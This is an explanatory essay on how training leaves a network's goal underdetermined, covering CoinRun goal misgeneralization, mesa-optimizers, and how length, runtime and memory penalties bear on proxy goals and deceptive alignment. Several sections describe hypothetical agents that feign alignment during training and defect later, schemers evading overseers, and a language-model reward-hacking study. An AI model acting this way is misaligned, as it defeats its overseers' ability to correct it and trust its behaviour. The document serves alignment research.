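# Memory-bounded simplicity and what it predicts about the goals networks learn

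## Why training data leave a network's goal open

To train a neural network, engineers choose an architecture, training situations and a measure of success, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until the network scores well. The score depends only on what the network does in the training situations, so many settings of the weights can earn the same score and still produce different behaviour elsewhere. If the network controls an agent, a system that acts to bring something about, training can therefore leave open what the agent will act to bring about.

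People who try to predict which goal a network will learn usually look for the simplest candidate, because they assume that training favours simple solutions. Which goal is simplest depends on how one measures simplicity. The usual measures are program length and running time. Researchers have given much less attention to a third measure, the amount of memory a computation needs.

### An agent that ran past the coin

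CoinRun is a platform video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of a level, a single coin lies at the far right, and monsters and other obstacles stand between them. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, presented at a conference in 2022) used the game to find out what such an agent learns to pursue. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end of each level, next to a wall. The network saw one frame of the game at a time and had no recurrent layer, so it carried nothing over from one step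 to the next.

After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

This behaviour could be described as either "go right" or "go to the wall". To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent kept going right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A single training run had thus produced two different proxies for the coin, moving right and being near the wall.

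Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a policy of always heading right, regardless of the coin, collected it in 55.50%. Collecting the coin is therefore weak evidence that the agent seeks it, because the coin often lies on the way.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. When this policy used the raw image, it called the expert on 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and on none without one. When it used the agent's internal features, it called the expert more often with the coin absent (13.4%) than with it present (6.1%). Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin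 at all. That may be slightly too strong, since the original agent missed moved coins somewhat less often than a policy that could not see them would have.

### The terms

The *base objective* is the loss or reward that training optimises, which in CoinRun is the reward for collecting the coin. The *learned objective* is the goal that best describes what the trained network pursues, in this case moving right. Observers infer it from behaviour, and the network need not represent it explicitly.

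A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained network that itself searches over options, such as plans or moves, for one that scores well on some objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) and defined it by internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in without searching for ways to do so, and an image classifier can have low error without optimising anything itself. The CoinRun agent may be only a set of reflexes for running and jumping, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

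A *proxy goal* agrees with the base objective in training but can differ from it elsewhere. Going right is a proxy for reaching the coin as long as the coin is on the right. *Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in situations where it differs from the intended one. The definition requires competence, so it excludes an agent that falls into the first pit of an unfamiliar level, which is mainly a failure of capability.

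A network is *deceptively aligned* if it behaves well in training as a means to a different goal. A hypothetical CoinRun agent of this kind would want to reach the right-hand wall but would have worked out that training rewards coins. It would collect every coin during training so that the learning algorithm would not change its goal. No CoinRun experiment has produced such an agent. Moving the coin during training would expose ordinary proxy pursuit but not deceptive alignment, because a deceptive agent would collect the moved coin too.

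### What the training levels leave out

On every training level, the coin is at the right-hand end, so the character reaches it by going right. A reward for reaching the end of the level would have come at the same moments as the reward for the coin. The learning algorithm receives nothing else that could distinguish the two goals, so another 100,000 levels of the same design would give the network more practice at jumping but no information about which goal to pursue.

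Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define this situation exactly in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. All the original CoinRun training levels are non-distinguishing. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of optimal on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C.

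They also prove that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. If the total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. Its average loss is therefore at most α. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it accepts any policy within ε of the best score, it can accept this one whenever α is no larger than ε. If a fraction β of the levels met after training are distinguishing, the same policy can fall short of the best score there by more than β times C. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely any given learning method is to produce it.

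The number of distinguishing levels needed varies with the game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried much smaller fractions, in three grid worlds where a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. With standard training, agents in two of these worlds still learned the proxy goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, while about 1% was enough in the third.

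Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels with high *regret*, meaning levels where the agent earns much less than the best possible policy would. An agent that runs past moved coins has high regret wherever the coin has moved, so the adversary chooses more of those levels. In the ideal case, a policy within ε of the best achievable worst-case regret provably comes within ε of the best score on any mixture of the available levels. With practical versions of the method, agents avoided learning the proxy at fractions of distinguishing levels where standard training failed, though in the world of keys and chests one version did worse than standard training because its estimates of regret were poor. The method also needs access to levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, and a correct reward on them. Because it works by supplying the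 missing evidence, it doesn't help predict what a network will learn when that evidence is unavailable.

### What decides when the data do not

A learning method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. The architecture, learning algorithm and starting weights all contribute to it. Langosco and colleagues expected networks to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy rests on features the network picks up more easily, or when it provides more frequent feedback.

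Several experiments show the effect of inductive bias by training different learners on the same data. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a language-model equivalent of CoinRun. They trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions in which the correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models with the options shuffled. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, fell from 0.82 to 0.31, and the share of its answers that were A rose from 0.26 to 0.94. Larger Qwen2.5 models given the same training kept solving the problems. Some models that learned the shortcut could still do the mathematics. Their written reasoning reached the right number, but they chose A anyway. Further training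 with shuffled answers removed the bias from some models and left others with a marked preference for A.

The order of training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained many of them to seek a different object. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in 276 new environments. Although training had never set one object against another, a single score per object predicted which of two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents kept preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked, so two agents with the same second stage can have different goals if their first stages differed.

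A plain-language description of the goals doesn't reveal the bias either. Brown and Young's agents generalised more by shape than by colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a maze where agents learned to seek a yellow line. When those agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, traced the colour preference to one colour channel of the image that the agents had come to rely on. The choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the same procedure with a different random seed could change the preference, so a network's goal depends partly on chance, which no measure of simplicity will predict.

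### Writing the bias down as a prior

A *prior* gives each candidate a weight before any data arrive. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes it as the expression of a learner's inductive assumptions, which no learner can do without. In the standard Bayesian rule, each new observation multiplies a candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that observation. A common factor then rescales all the weights. In a comparison of two candidates the common factor cancels, which leaves:

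(weight of "right" ÷ weight of "coin") after the data = (fit of "right" ÷ fit of "coin") × (weight of "right" ÷ weight of "coin") before the data

Sterkenburg's setting is predicting sequences of bits. To apply the rule to goals, we can define a goal's fit as the probability that a capable agent with that goal earns the reward on all the training levels. The two goals fit the original levels equally well, so the first ratio on the right-hand side is 1, and the ratio of posterior weights equals the ratio of prior weights. If the prior favoured going right by four to one, the odds are still four to one after 100,000 levels.

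A few training levels with the coin moved would change these odds. Suppose an agent that seeks the coin always gets it, and one that merely goes right gets it 55.5% of the time, as the crude policy of Armstrong and colleagues did. Each rewarded level with a moved coin then multiplies the odds in favor of going right by 0.555. Odds of four to one fall below even after three such levels, and to about one to ninety after ten.

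Real training does not follow the rule this closely. By this arithmetic, a handful of distinguishing levels should outweigh any moderate prior, yet standard training in the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues could need them to make up a tenth of all levels. Gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm, adjusts one set of weights step by step and does not keep track of rival hypotheses. A prior is best read as a summary of which solutions a learning method tends to reach. It is most useful where the data don't distinguish between goals, because the prediction then depends entirely on the prior.

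### Three measures of simplicity

Armstrong and colleagues express the common view that an AI selects the simplest goal compatible with its data. One can turn this view into a prior by giving each solution a complexity score and assigning less weight to solutions with higher scores. If each extra unit of complexity halves the weight, then between two solutions that fit the data equally well, the odds in favor of the simpler one are 2 to the power of the difference in their scores. The prediction then depends entirely on how one scores complexity.

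*Description length* is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function. *Runtime* is the number of steps a computation takes. *Memory* here means working memory, the number of bits a computation must hold at once while it runs. For networks, the word can also mean other things, such as the information stored in the weights.

Hubinger and colleagues mention in passing that training could favour algorithms with "low time or space complexity", where space means memory, but they follow up only the case of time. The CoinRun agent's behaviour doesn't show whether training favours short programs, fast ones or ones that use little memory. An agent that goes right doesn't need to recognise a coin, locate it or keep track of it, so going right is plausibly the simpler goal by all three measures. The measures do not always agree, however. A short program may run for a very long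 time, and a fast one may rely on a large table of stored results. Where the measures disagree, does the choice among them change the prediction of which goal a network will learn and whether it will search for ways to achieve it?

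## What penalties on program length and runtime predict

Alignment researchers have worked out what penalties on program length and on runtime predict, mostly by informal argument. Sequence prediction theory has exact versions of these penalties, which show that how heavily runtime is penalized matters as much as whether it is penalized at all.

### Two priors over programs

Imagine feeding random coin flips to a universal computer, one that can run any program, and letting it read them as its program. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string of bits is the probability that the computer's output begins with that string. The coin flips spell out a particular program p, which is |p| bits long, with probability 2^−|p|. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, accordingly writes the prior of a string x as a sum:

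M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, over every program p whose output begins with x

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, and runtime does not enter at all. No algorithm can compute M exactly.

Schmidhuber wanted a computable prior. He assumed that the process generating the data had limited time, and he postulated that the total probability of all strings that no program can produce within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t. His *speed prior* satisfies this postulate and can be defined through a search that proceeds in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so each extra bit of length halves the number of steps a program gets.

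Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that each program contributes 2^(−2|p|) ÷ t to this prior, up to a constant factor, where t is its runtime. They also proposed a variant that charges less for length:

S(x) = Σ 2^−|p| ÷ t = Σ 2^−(|p| + log₂ t)

Under the variant, doubling a program's runtime adds the same penalty as making the program one bit longer, as *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, an online post from 2018, also points out. Running a thousand times as long adds only about ten bits to the penalty.

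Suppose program A has 100 bits and runs for 2^20 steps, about a million, while program B has 110 bits and runs for 32 steps. The Solomonoff prior favours A by 1,024 to one. The variant speed prior favours B by 32 to one, because B's total penalty is 115 bits and A's is 120. Schmidhuber's original speed prior, which counts every bit of length twice, favours A by 32 to one.

Such a small penalty on runtime does little harm to prediction. Filan and colleagues consider data whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Over n predictions, the variant's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true distribution by at most the order of √(n log n). If the data are also deterministic, the variant makes only a logarithmic number of errors. These theorems are about predicting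 bits, and to apply them to goals we must assume that training picks networks roughly as such a prior picks programs, which the theorems do not show.

### Length favours search, runtime discourages it

Hubinger and colleagues expect a length penalty to favour mesa-optimizers because search is a way to compress behaviour. If a network stores the right move for each situation, its description grows with the number of situations. It can instead store a procedure that generates candidate moves, predicts their results and picks the one that scores best on some objective, and that procedure stays the same length however many situations arise.

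In their example, a list of every turn through a long, complicated maze has a high description length, while a general path-finding program is fairly short. A learning method that selects short programs might therefore produce a solver for all mazes after training on only one. The argument applies only to tasks with many details and a common structure, such as chess or Go. It doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, where simple rules are enough for perfect play, or to classifying random noise, which has no structure to exploit.

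A runtime penalty should have the opposite effect, because a mesa-optimizer repeats its search every time it acts. The learning algorithm can instead do this work once, during training, and leave the network with heuristics that quickly produce good moves. Hubinger and colleagues offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, about boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. They suggest that among the circuits that solve a given problem, neither the one with the fewest gates nor the one whose longest chain of gates is shortest can be a mesa-optimizer.

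Varied tasks may reward search even without a length penalty. In a toy model, Hubinger and colleagues suppose that an environment has N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. The learning algorithm can spend P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. It spends f(x) of them on building a network that can itself apply x bits at runtime, and it spreads the rest over the N instances. The optimization applied to each instance is then:

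(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Heuristics for one instance are useless on the others, but the network can apply all of its search to whichever instance it faces. If each further bit of runtime search is harder to build than the last, the total is greatest when one more would take N bits of training effort. The more varied the environment, the more search is worth building in, until the network runs out of time to carry it out. Hubinger and colleagues add that a network has more time for its computations if it can save intermediate results and return to them. They expect such storage to favour mesa-optimizers by weakening the implicit penalty on runtime.

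Neither penalty determines what gradient descent will find. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a search procedure may bring no benefit until most of its parts are in place. Training could therefore fail to find a mesa-optimizer even when one is the shortest solution.

### Cheap proxies

A network that does search needs an objective. More goals agree with the base objective in training than agree with it everywhere, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that some proxy goals will have shorter descriptions than any goal that is right in all situations. Their example is evolution. To pursue the spread of their genes, early humans would have needed an innate model of DNA, because nothing they could see or touch revealed its existence. Food and pain are closely tied to sensory input, so a brain can specify them briefly.

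A large number of candidate goals does not by itself make any of them short. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay, disputes a related inference, that AIs are likely to scheme because schemers can have a wider variety of goals than non-schemers. Under a length penalty, that variety makes scheming more likely only if it includes a goal shorter than the intended one. If the intended goal is simple, there may be few shorter alternatives.

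Runtime gives a separate reason to expect proxies. An agent that pursues the base objective directly may have to work out how its options affect that objective each time it acts. Training can do this work in advance by making the network care about something that usually leads to the objective. In the evolutionary example, a child who cared only about reproduction would have to realise that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later. A child who feels pain has a reason to avoid stubbing its toe without making that inference. This works when the proxy is stably related to the base objective, but Hubinger and colleagues think that an agent with an imperfect proxy could still perform better than one pursuing the base objective directly, if the proxy frees enough computation for better plans.

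They therefore call a runtime penalty a "double-edged sword", because it makes learned search less likely but makes any search that does arise more likely to pursue a proxy. The two penalties probably favour the same goal for the CoinRun agent, but they may favour different goals elsewhere. In chess, "checkmate the opponent" is a short goal to specify once a program has the rules, but finding moves that lead to it can take enormous calculation. A table of piece values adds more to the program's length but is much quicker to consult. A length penalty could then favour the true goal while a runtime penalty favoured the piece values as a proxy.

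### Are the smallest circuits free of unwanted optimizers?

In his 2018 post *Open question*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. He used the term for a reasoner with its own aims that predicts well only because good predictors survive. Someone searching for an algorithm that has predicted well so far might find a daemon and rely on it. When circumstances change, the daemon may start to give predictions that serve its own aims. Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for the Solomonoff prior, but suspected that they are not a problem for a method that selects only for computational efficiency.

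His intuition was that it cannot. A daemon uses some of its gates to decide whether to predict well, and in training the answer is always yes. A circuit with that answer built in would be smaller, and it could never decide to predict badly.

Christiano saw two obstacles to a proof. Daemons had no clear definition, and a daemon's reasoning might be cryptographically scrambled. If so, no efficient procedure could remove the daemon from the circuit, which would rule out the most natural way of showing that a smaller circuit exists. He also thought the question had little practical importance in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods are strongly biased towards short descriptions.

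Evan Hubinger gave a negative answer in 2019, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. He calls a policy deceptive if it generalises in a way that leads to a malign failure. His argument has two premises and a construction:

1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score first searches for a good policy and then runs it. A possible example is a set of tasks in which the circuit receives training data and has to classify a new image.
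2. On at least one of these tasks, the policy that the search finds is deceptive.
3. Now merge the whole set into one large task. Each run takes place inside one of the original tasks and never crosses into another, and the rewards stay the same.
4. A circuit reaches the required score on the merged task exactly when it reaches the required average on the original set. The same circuit is therefore the smallest for both.
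5. This circuit runs a deceptive policy whenever it meets the bad task. There is thus a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

The second premise is plausible because selecting for a small circuit does not push that circuit to look for small circuits itself. The quickest search might be for short programs that perform well, and those may be deceptive. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". He suggested that the counterexample might fail under a different measure that pushed the selected circuit to search only over minimal circuits, but he knew of none.

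A commenter on the post observed that the construction never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so any other property would do. The proof also does not require the circuit to search. It shows that if a minimal circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then there is a single task whose minimal circuit has that property too. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general, and replied that the story about search is meant to make the premises believable.

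Another commenter doubted the first premise. People train image classifiers because they cannot write the finished program directly, but running that program would be faster than training a new one. If selection for efficiency removes deceptive reasoning as wasteful, it should also remove the search and leave only its result. With several tasks, the circuit could identify the current one and apply the best policy for it. In a deterministic environment, a lookup table would need only the best sequence of actions.

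Hubinger had allowed that the smallest circuit for a few tasks would probably be a lookup table. But the table grows with every task, while a learning algorithm takes a constant amount of time per task, so with enough tasks the learner becomes the smaller of the two. He added that a giant table requires a very large circuit, even if lookups are fast. His example was finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, a task at which he would be surprised if anything beat gradient descent. The commenter conceded that a table would not work for unlimited inputs, but still expected the best solution to consist of very good heuristics for the specific problem, with no general-purpose search.

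The example of convex functions is some evidence that a minimal circuit can search. If Hubinger is right about it, it also counts against the conjecture that he and his colleagues had published three months earlier. It gives much weaker support to the second premise, since a program that finds the minimum of a convex function has no further goals. Hubinger's conclusion would be worrying if some set of tasks were so varied that the approach with the lowest penalty was to find and run policies with goals of their own, but neither side offered a worked example of such a set.

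Part of the disagreement came from treating minimal circuits and fast programs as the same thing. In a circuit without loops, each gate lengthens the description and performs one operation, so a penalty on the number of gates penalizes both length and total work. A lookup table does badly under that penalty but can do very well when only runtime is penalized, which makes the hard-coding objection stronger in that case.

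### Deception under a joint penalty

Hubinger and colleagues use a small grid world to show why deceptive alignment could benefit an agent. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B. It plays five episodes, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once, whereas if it goes to A in both training episodes, it can reach B in the remaining three. To follow this plan, the agent must have a goal that extends beyond the current episode, know something about what training rewards, and expect training to end.

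They expect the length penalty to favor a deceptive agent and the runtime penalty to favor an agent that has the base objective as its own goal. The non-deceptive agent must store the whole objective, whereas a deceptive agent can infer parts of it from its surroundings and so may have a shorter description. But the deceptive agent needs extra runtime to work out which behavior training rewards and to watch for a chance to defect. On a complex task, this extra runtime could be small compared with what the task itself requires.

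*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous post from 2022, weighs the penalties on program length and runtime against each other by comparing three programs. A fast honest program stores a good proxy for the base objective and pursues it. A simple deceptive program stores only the simplest possible goal, and in every episode it works out again that it must satisfy the training process and how to do so. A fast deceptive program stores its own goal, the honest program's proxy, and a test for whether training is over. "Honest" means only that the program isn't pretending, and its proxy may still fail in new situations.

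The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so it scores worse under any mixture of the two penalties. The simple deceptive program is slower than the honest one but may be shorter, so the outcome depends on whether storing a fact is penalized more than deriving it again each time. The post argues that storing is penalized less, because deriving a fact by search means considering several wrong candidates.

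One commenter replied that a capable agent could work out the base objective with little extra effort, since it has to understand its environment anyway. The post's author answered that an honest agent could then save storage in the same way, by having the goal of finding out what its environment calls for and doing it. It would still skip the extra reasoning about why to cooperate. Another commenter objected to the idea of an optimizer that can be given any goal, because a trained network's goals may be inseparable from its skills. The author agreed that real networks would look nothing like the three programs.

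The formal speed priors favour the honest program less readily than the post's argument does. Under Filan and colleagues' variant, a deceptive program that is k bits shorter than the honest one loses only if its extra reasoning multiplies the runtime by more than 2^k. A saving of 20 bits would outweigh a millionfold slowdown. Schmidhuber's original prior is even more lenient towards the shorter, slower program. The case against deception therefore needs a much larger runtime penalty than these speed priors impose.

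Real training may penalize runtime. A network with a fixed number of layers has a hard limit on consecutive steps, and if developers with a fixed budget double the computation per episode, they can run only half as many episodes. The post proposes limiting computation deliberately, by giving a network very little at first and adding more only until it performs well.

The effect of a runtime penalty also depends on whether it applies to a program's maximum computation on any input or to its average across inputs, a distinction Paul Colognese draws in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022). If the penalty applies only to the maximum, a deceptive program can use the spare time on easy inputs for extra reasoning without increasing its penalty. A penalty on the average increases with extra reasoning on any input. One way to penalize the average is to let a network answer from an early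 layer and reward it for doing so.

Too strong a penalty on runtime also hurts generalization. The fastest program that fits the training data may be little more than a lookup table, which fails on anything new. Hubinger has also pointed to *double descent*, in which a network's errors on new data first fall as the network grows, rise to a peak at about the size where it can just fit its training data, and then fall again. If the smallest network counts as the fastest, choosing the fastest one that fits would select a network at that peak.

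Both posts make an exception for agents with memory. The anonymous author warns that if an agent can carry information from one episode to the next outside its weights, it can reason about deception once and reuse the conclusion, so the added runtime per episode becomes negligible. Colognese notes that memory weakens a speed penalty. The runtime argument against deception thus assumes that the agent must repeat its reasoning in each episode.

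### How large the costs are

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate how large these effects are. He defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later, a form of deceptive alignment. He first distinguishes several meanings of "simple". *Re-writing simplicity* is the length of a network's algorithm when written in a language such as Python, and it depends on the language chosen. *Parameter simplicity* is the number of weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers the second measure because weights are a resource that training has to allocate, and an algorithm that uses fewer leaves more for other purposes. *Trivial simplicity* means only that a hypothesis has a high prior probability, so arguing that schemers are likely because they are simple in this sense assumes the conclusion.

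He then estimates how many weights a schemer's simpler goal could save. Suppose a network with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, so leaving one out would save a millionth of the network. This overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand what its trainers want in order to fake it. Both networks therefore have the concept, and the honest one needs extra weights only to connect it to its motivation. If there were 2^50 concepts to choose from, 50 bits would be enough to point to any of them. At one weight per bit, a shorter pointer could save at most about one twenty-billionth of the network.

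Carlsmith adds that if training did select very strongly for simple goals, it should produce schemers with goals unrelated to their training. A network trained to collect gold coins might learn the goal of maximising hydrogen if that were the simplest long-term goal. He finds this implausible, partly because the path training takes probably matters.

The schemer's simpler goal has to be weighed against its extra reasoning. As Carlsmith describes it, a schemer has to conclude that doing well in training serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to act, while its overseers may be setting traps. It may also try to undermine them in the meantime without being caught, which takes still more reasoning. To estimate the first of these tasks alone, he imagines a network of 1,000 layers that can perform up to 10,000 consecutive steps on each input. If deciding to play along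 takes ten of those steps, it uses 0.1% of the available computation. That is a thousand times the share of weights he assumed a simpler goal might save, so he concludes that the extra runtime probably outweighs the saving.

The comparison assumes that a given percentage of computation matters about as much as the same percentage of weights, but the formal speed priors weight them very differently. Under Filan and colleagues' variant, running 0.1% longer adds a penalty of about 0.0014 bits, so shortening the program by one bit would more than outweigh it. Carlsmith describes his calculation as hazy and lists conditions that could change the result. The network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its main task, or store its decision instead of making it again for every input, though storing it may take up weights. He also thinks that both effects could easily be lost in the noise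 of training, where the choice of when to stop training may matter more than a 0.1% difference in computation.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the argument from length in the opposite direction. It proposes an AI that explains the world through theories of cause and effect and gives shorter theories more weight. One worry is that a theory could fit the data and also contain an agent with a hidden agenda. The paper argues that just ten extra bits of instructions for such an agent would cut the theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024, and that an elaborate agenda would need many more bits. The additions would probably also make the theory's predictions worse. The paper calls for more research on the threat.

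This contradicts Hubinger and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Adding an agenda to a given honest theory always makes it longer, just as the fast deceptive program is longer than the honest one it copies. But their concern is a program built around a short goal from the start, which might be shorter than every honest alternative. The factor of 1,024 does not apply to that program.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) proposes choosing the language model answer whose consequences have the shortest causal description. It argues that this rule disfavors agreeing with a falsehood, because each imagined future then needs special rules to keep the falsehood consistent. The rule chooses among finished answers and does not affect what a network learns, but a deceptive agent might also face a length penalty if it had to maintain a detailed cover story.

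All of these predictions rest on argument, and none of them comes from measuring how trained networks trade length against time.

| Penalty | Learned search | Proxy goals | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | More likely where one short procedure covers many situations | Favours goals with short definitions | Disputed: a deceptive program may store a shorter goal, but adding deception to an honest program lengthens it |
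| Runtime | Less likely, unless situations are too varied to hard-code | Favours goals that take little work to pursue | Less likely, because of the extra reasoning, unless the agent can store its conclusions |
| Both together | Depends on the price of a step relative to a bit | Favours goals that are both short and quick to pursue | Less likely if time is expensive enough, but not at the price the formal speed priors set |

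## What memory means in a program and in a network

An agent that stores its conclusions doesn't have to derive them again, but it needs somewhere to keep them. Alignment researchers have seldom accounted for that storage. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* lists four priors that a network might have, which penalize the number of states in an equivalent Turing machine, the number of steps it runs for, the number of gates in an equivalent circuit, and the depth of that circuit. None of them directly penalizes the amount of memory a computation needs. Adding such a penalty requires choosing what to count, because "memory" can mean several things, and the totals for a single policy can differ by a factor of 50,000 depending on which meaning is used.

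### Four quantities called memory

*Weight storage* is the information held in a network's parameters. These stay fixed while the trained network runs, so they correspond to the text of a program, and their information counts toward description length. A network with n weights of b bits each takes up nb bits on disk, but it may contain much less information, since many settings of the weights can compute nearly the same function.

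Goodfire AI's *From SLT to AIT*, a post that extends results about Solomonoff's prior to neural networks, uses a more exact measure. It is based on the fraction of the volume of a bounded region of possible weight settings that computes a given function to within a chosen tolerance. The function's description length is the negative logarithm of that fraction. If one setting in 1,024 comes close enough, specifying the function takes ten bits, however many weights the network has.

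*Working memory* is the most bits a computation holds at once. Complexity theorists call it space and usually measure it on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols in the cells of a tape. In *Power from Random Strings* (2005), Allender, Buhrman and colleagues count the read-write cells that the machine visits before it stops. The input is on a separate read-only tape, whose cells are not counted. A program can therefore look up any bit in a billion-bit input using only a few dozen cells, enough to hold the bit's address.

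*Carried state* is the information an agent keeps from one time step to the next. An agent can need a lot of working memory without needing any carried state. For example, a chess program that receives the full position every turn may hold thousands of half-explored lines while it chooses a move, then discard them all. The CoinRun agent had no carried state either.

The *number of states* measures the memory of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of internal states. Its current state determines what it does, and its current state and latest observation determine its next state. Since k bits can distinguish 2^k states, an automaton with m states has log₂ m bits of memory, rounded up. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) use this conversion to define a machine's space. If the machine's tape has ℓ cells and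 its control unit has S states, its space is ℓ + log₂ S, because doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell.

The same memory can be measured in states or in carried bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of states, so the choice of measure greatly affects a penalty on memory.

### Adding space to program length

Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, ignores how long a program runs and how much space it takes. Leonid Levin's time-bounded version, defined here for a string x, adds the logarithm of the runtime:

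Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t, over programs p that produce x in t steps

The course slides *Lecture 9. Resource bounded KC* explain the logarithm in Kt by imagining that x is created by chance. Guessing a program of |p| bits takes about 2^|p| attempts, and running it takes t steps, so the "age" of x is the smallest value of 2^|p| × t among programs that produce x. Kt is the logarithm of that age, so it trades length against runtime at the same rate as the speed prior that Filan and colleagues proposed. Complexity theorists still use Kt. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) defines it in the same way, with the logarithm rounded up.

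The space-bounded measure of Allender and colleagues adds the space itself, without a logarithm:

KS(x) = the smallest value of |p| + s, over programs p that produce x using s cells

The two measures can rank programs in opposite orders. Suppose program A is 100 bits long, runs for 2^20 steps and uses 1,000 cells, while program B is 300 bits long, runs for 2^40 steps and uses 50 cells. Levin's formula gives A a score of 120 and B a score of 340. The space formula gives A 1,100 and B 350, so it ranks B as simpler even though B is three times as long and takes about a million times as many steps. Limiting memory still limits runtime, because a machine that halts can never repeat a configuration and s cells allow only a limited number of configurations. Kt is therefore never more than a constant times KS.

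Both measures also depend on which universal computer runs the programs. Switching computers changes Kt by at most a term that grows with the logarithm of the string's length, and KS by at most a constant factor. A prediction would therefore mean little if it depended on one program needing 10% less space than another.

Allender, Koucký and colleagues, in *The Pervasive Reach of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity in Computational Complexity Theory*, compare KS with two measures that weight space differently. Ks adds only log₂ s to the program's length, while KB adds 2^s. They designed KB to match the size of *branching programs*. A branching program is a diagram of nodes. At each node the computation checks one input bit and follows one of two arrows to another node, until it reaches an answer. The size of a branching program is its number of nodes. They prove that KB and the size of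 the smallest branching program stay within a fixed power of each other, apart from a small correction. The computation remembers only which node it has reached, so KB in effect counts every possible state rather than every bit of memory, as KS does.

### The smallest automaton for a policy

An agent's state count is meaningful only if it includes just the states the agent needs, since anyone can add redundant ones. Game theorists have solved this problem for players of repeated games. After any history of play, what a strategy prescribes from then on is itself a strategy. Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, define a strategy's complexity as the number of different strategies it induces in this way. They observe that this equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry out the original strategy. Neyman, in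 *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, states a similar result that considers only histories that the strategy's own moves allow.

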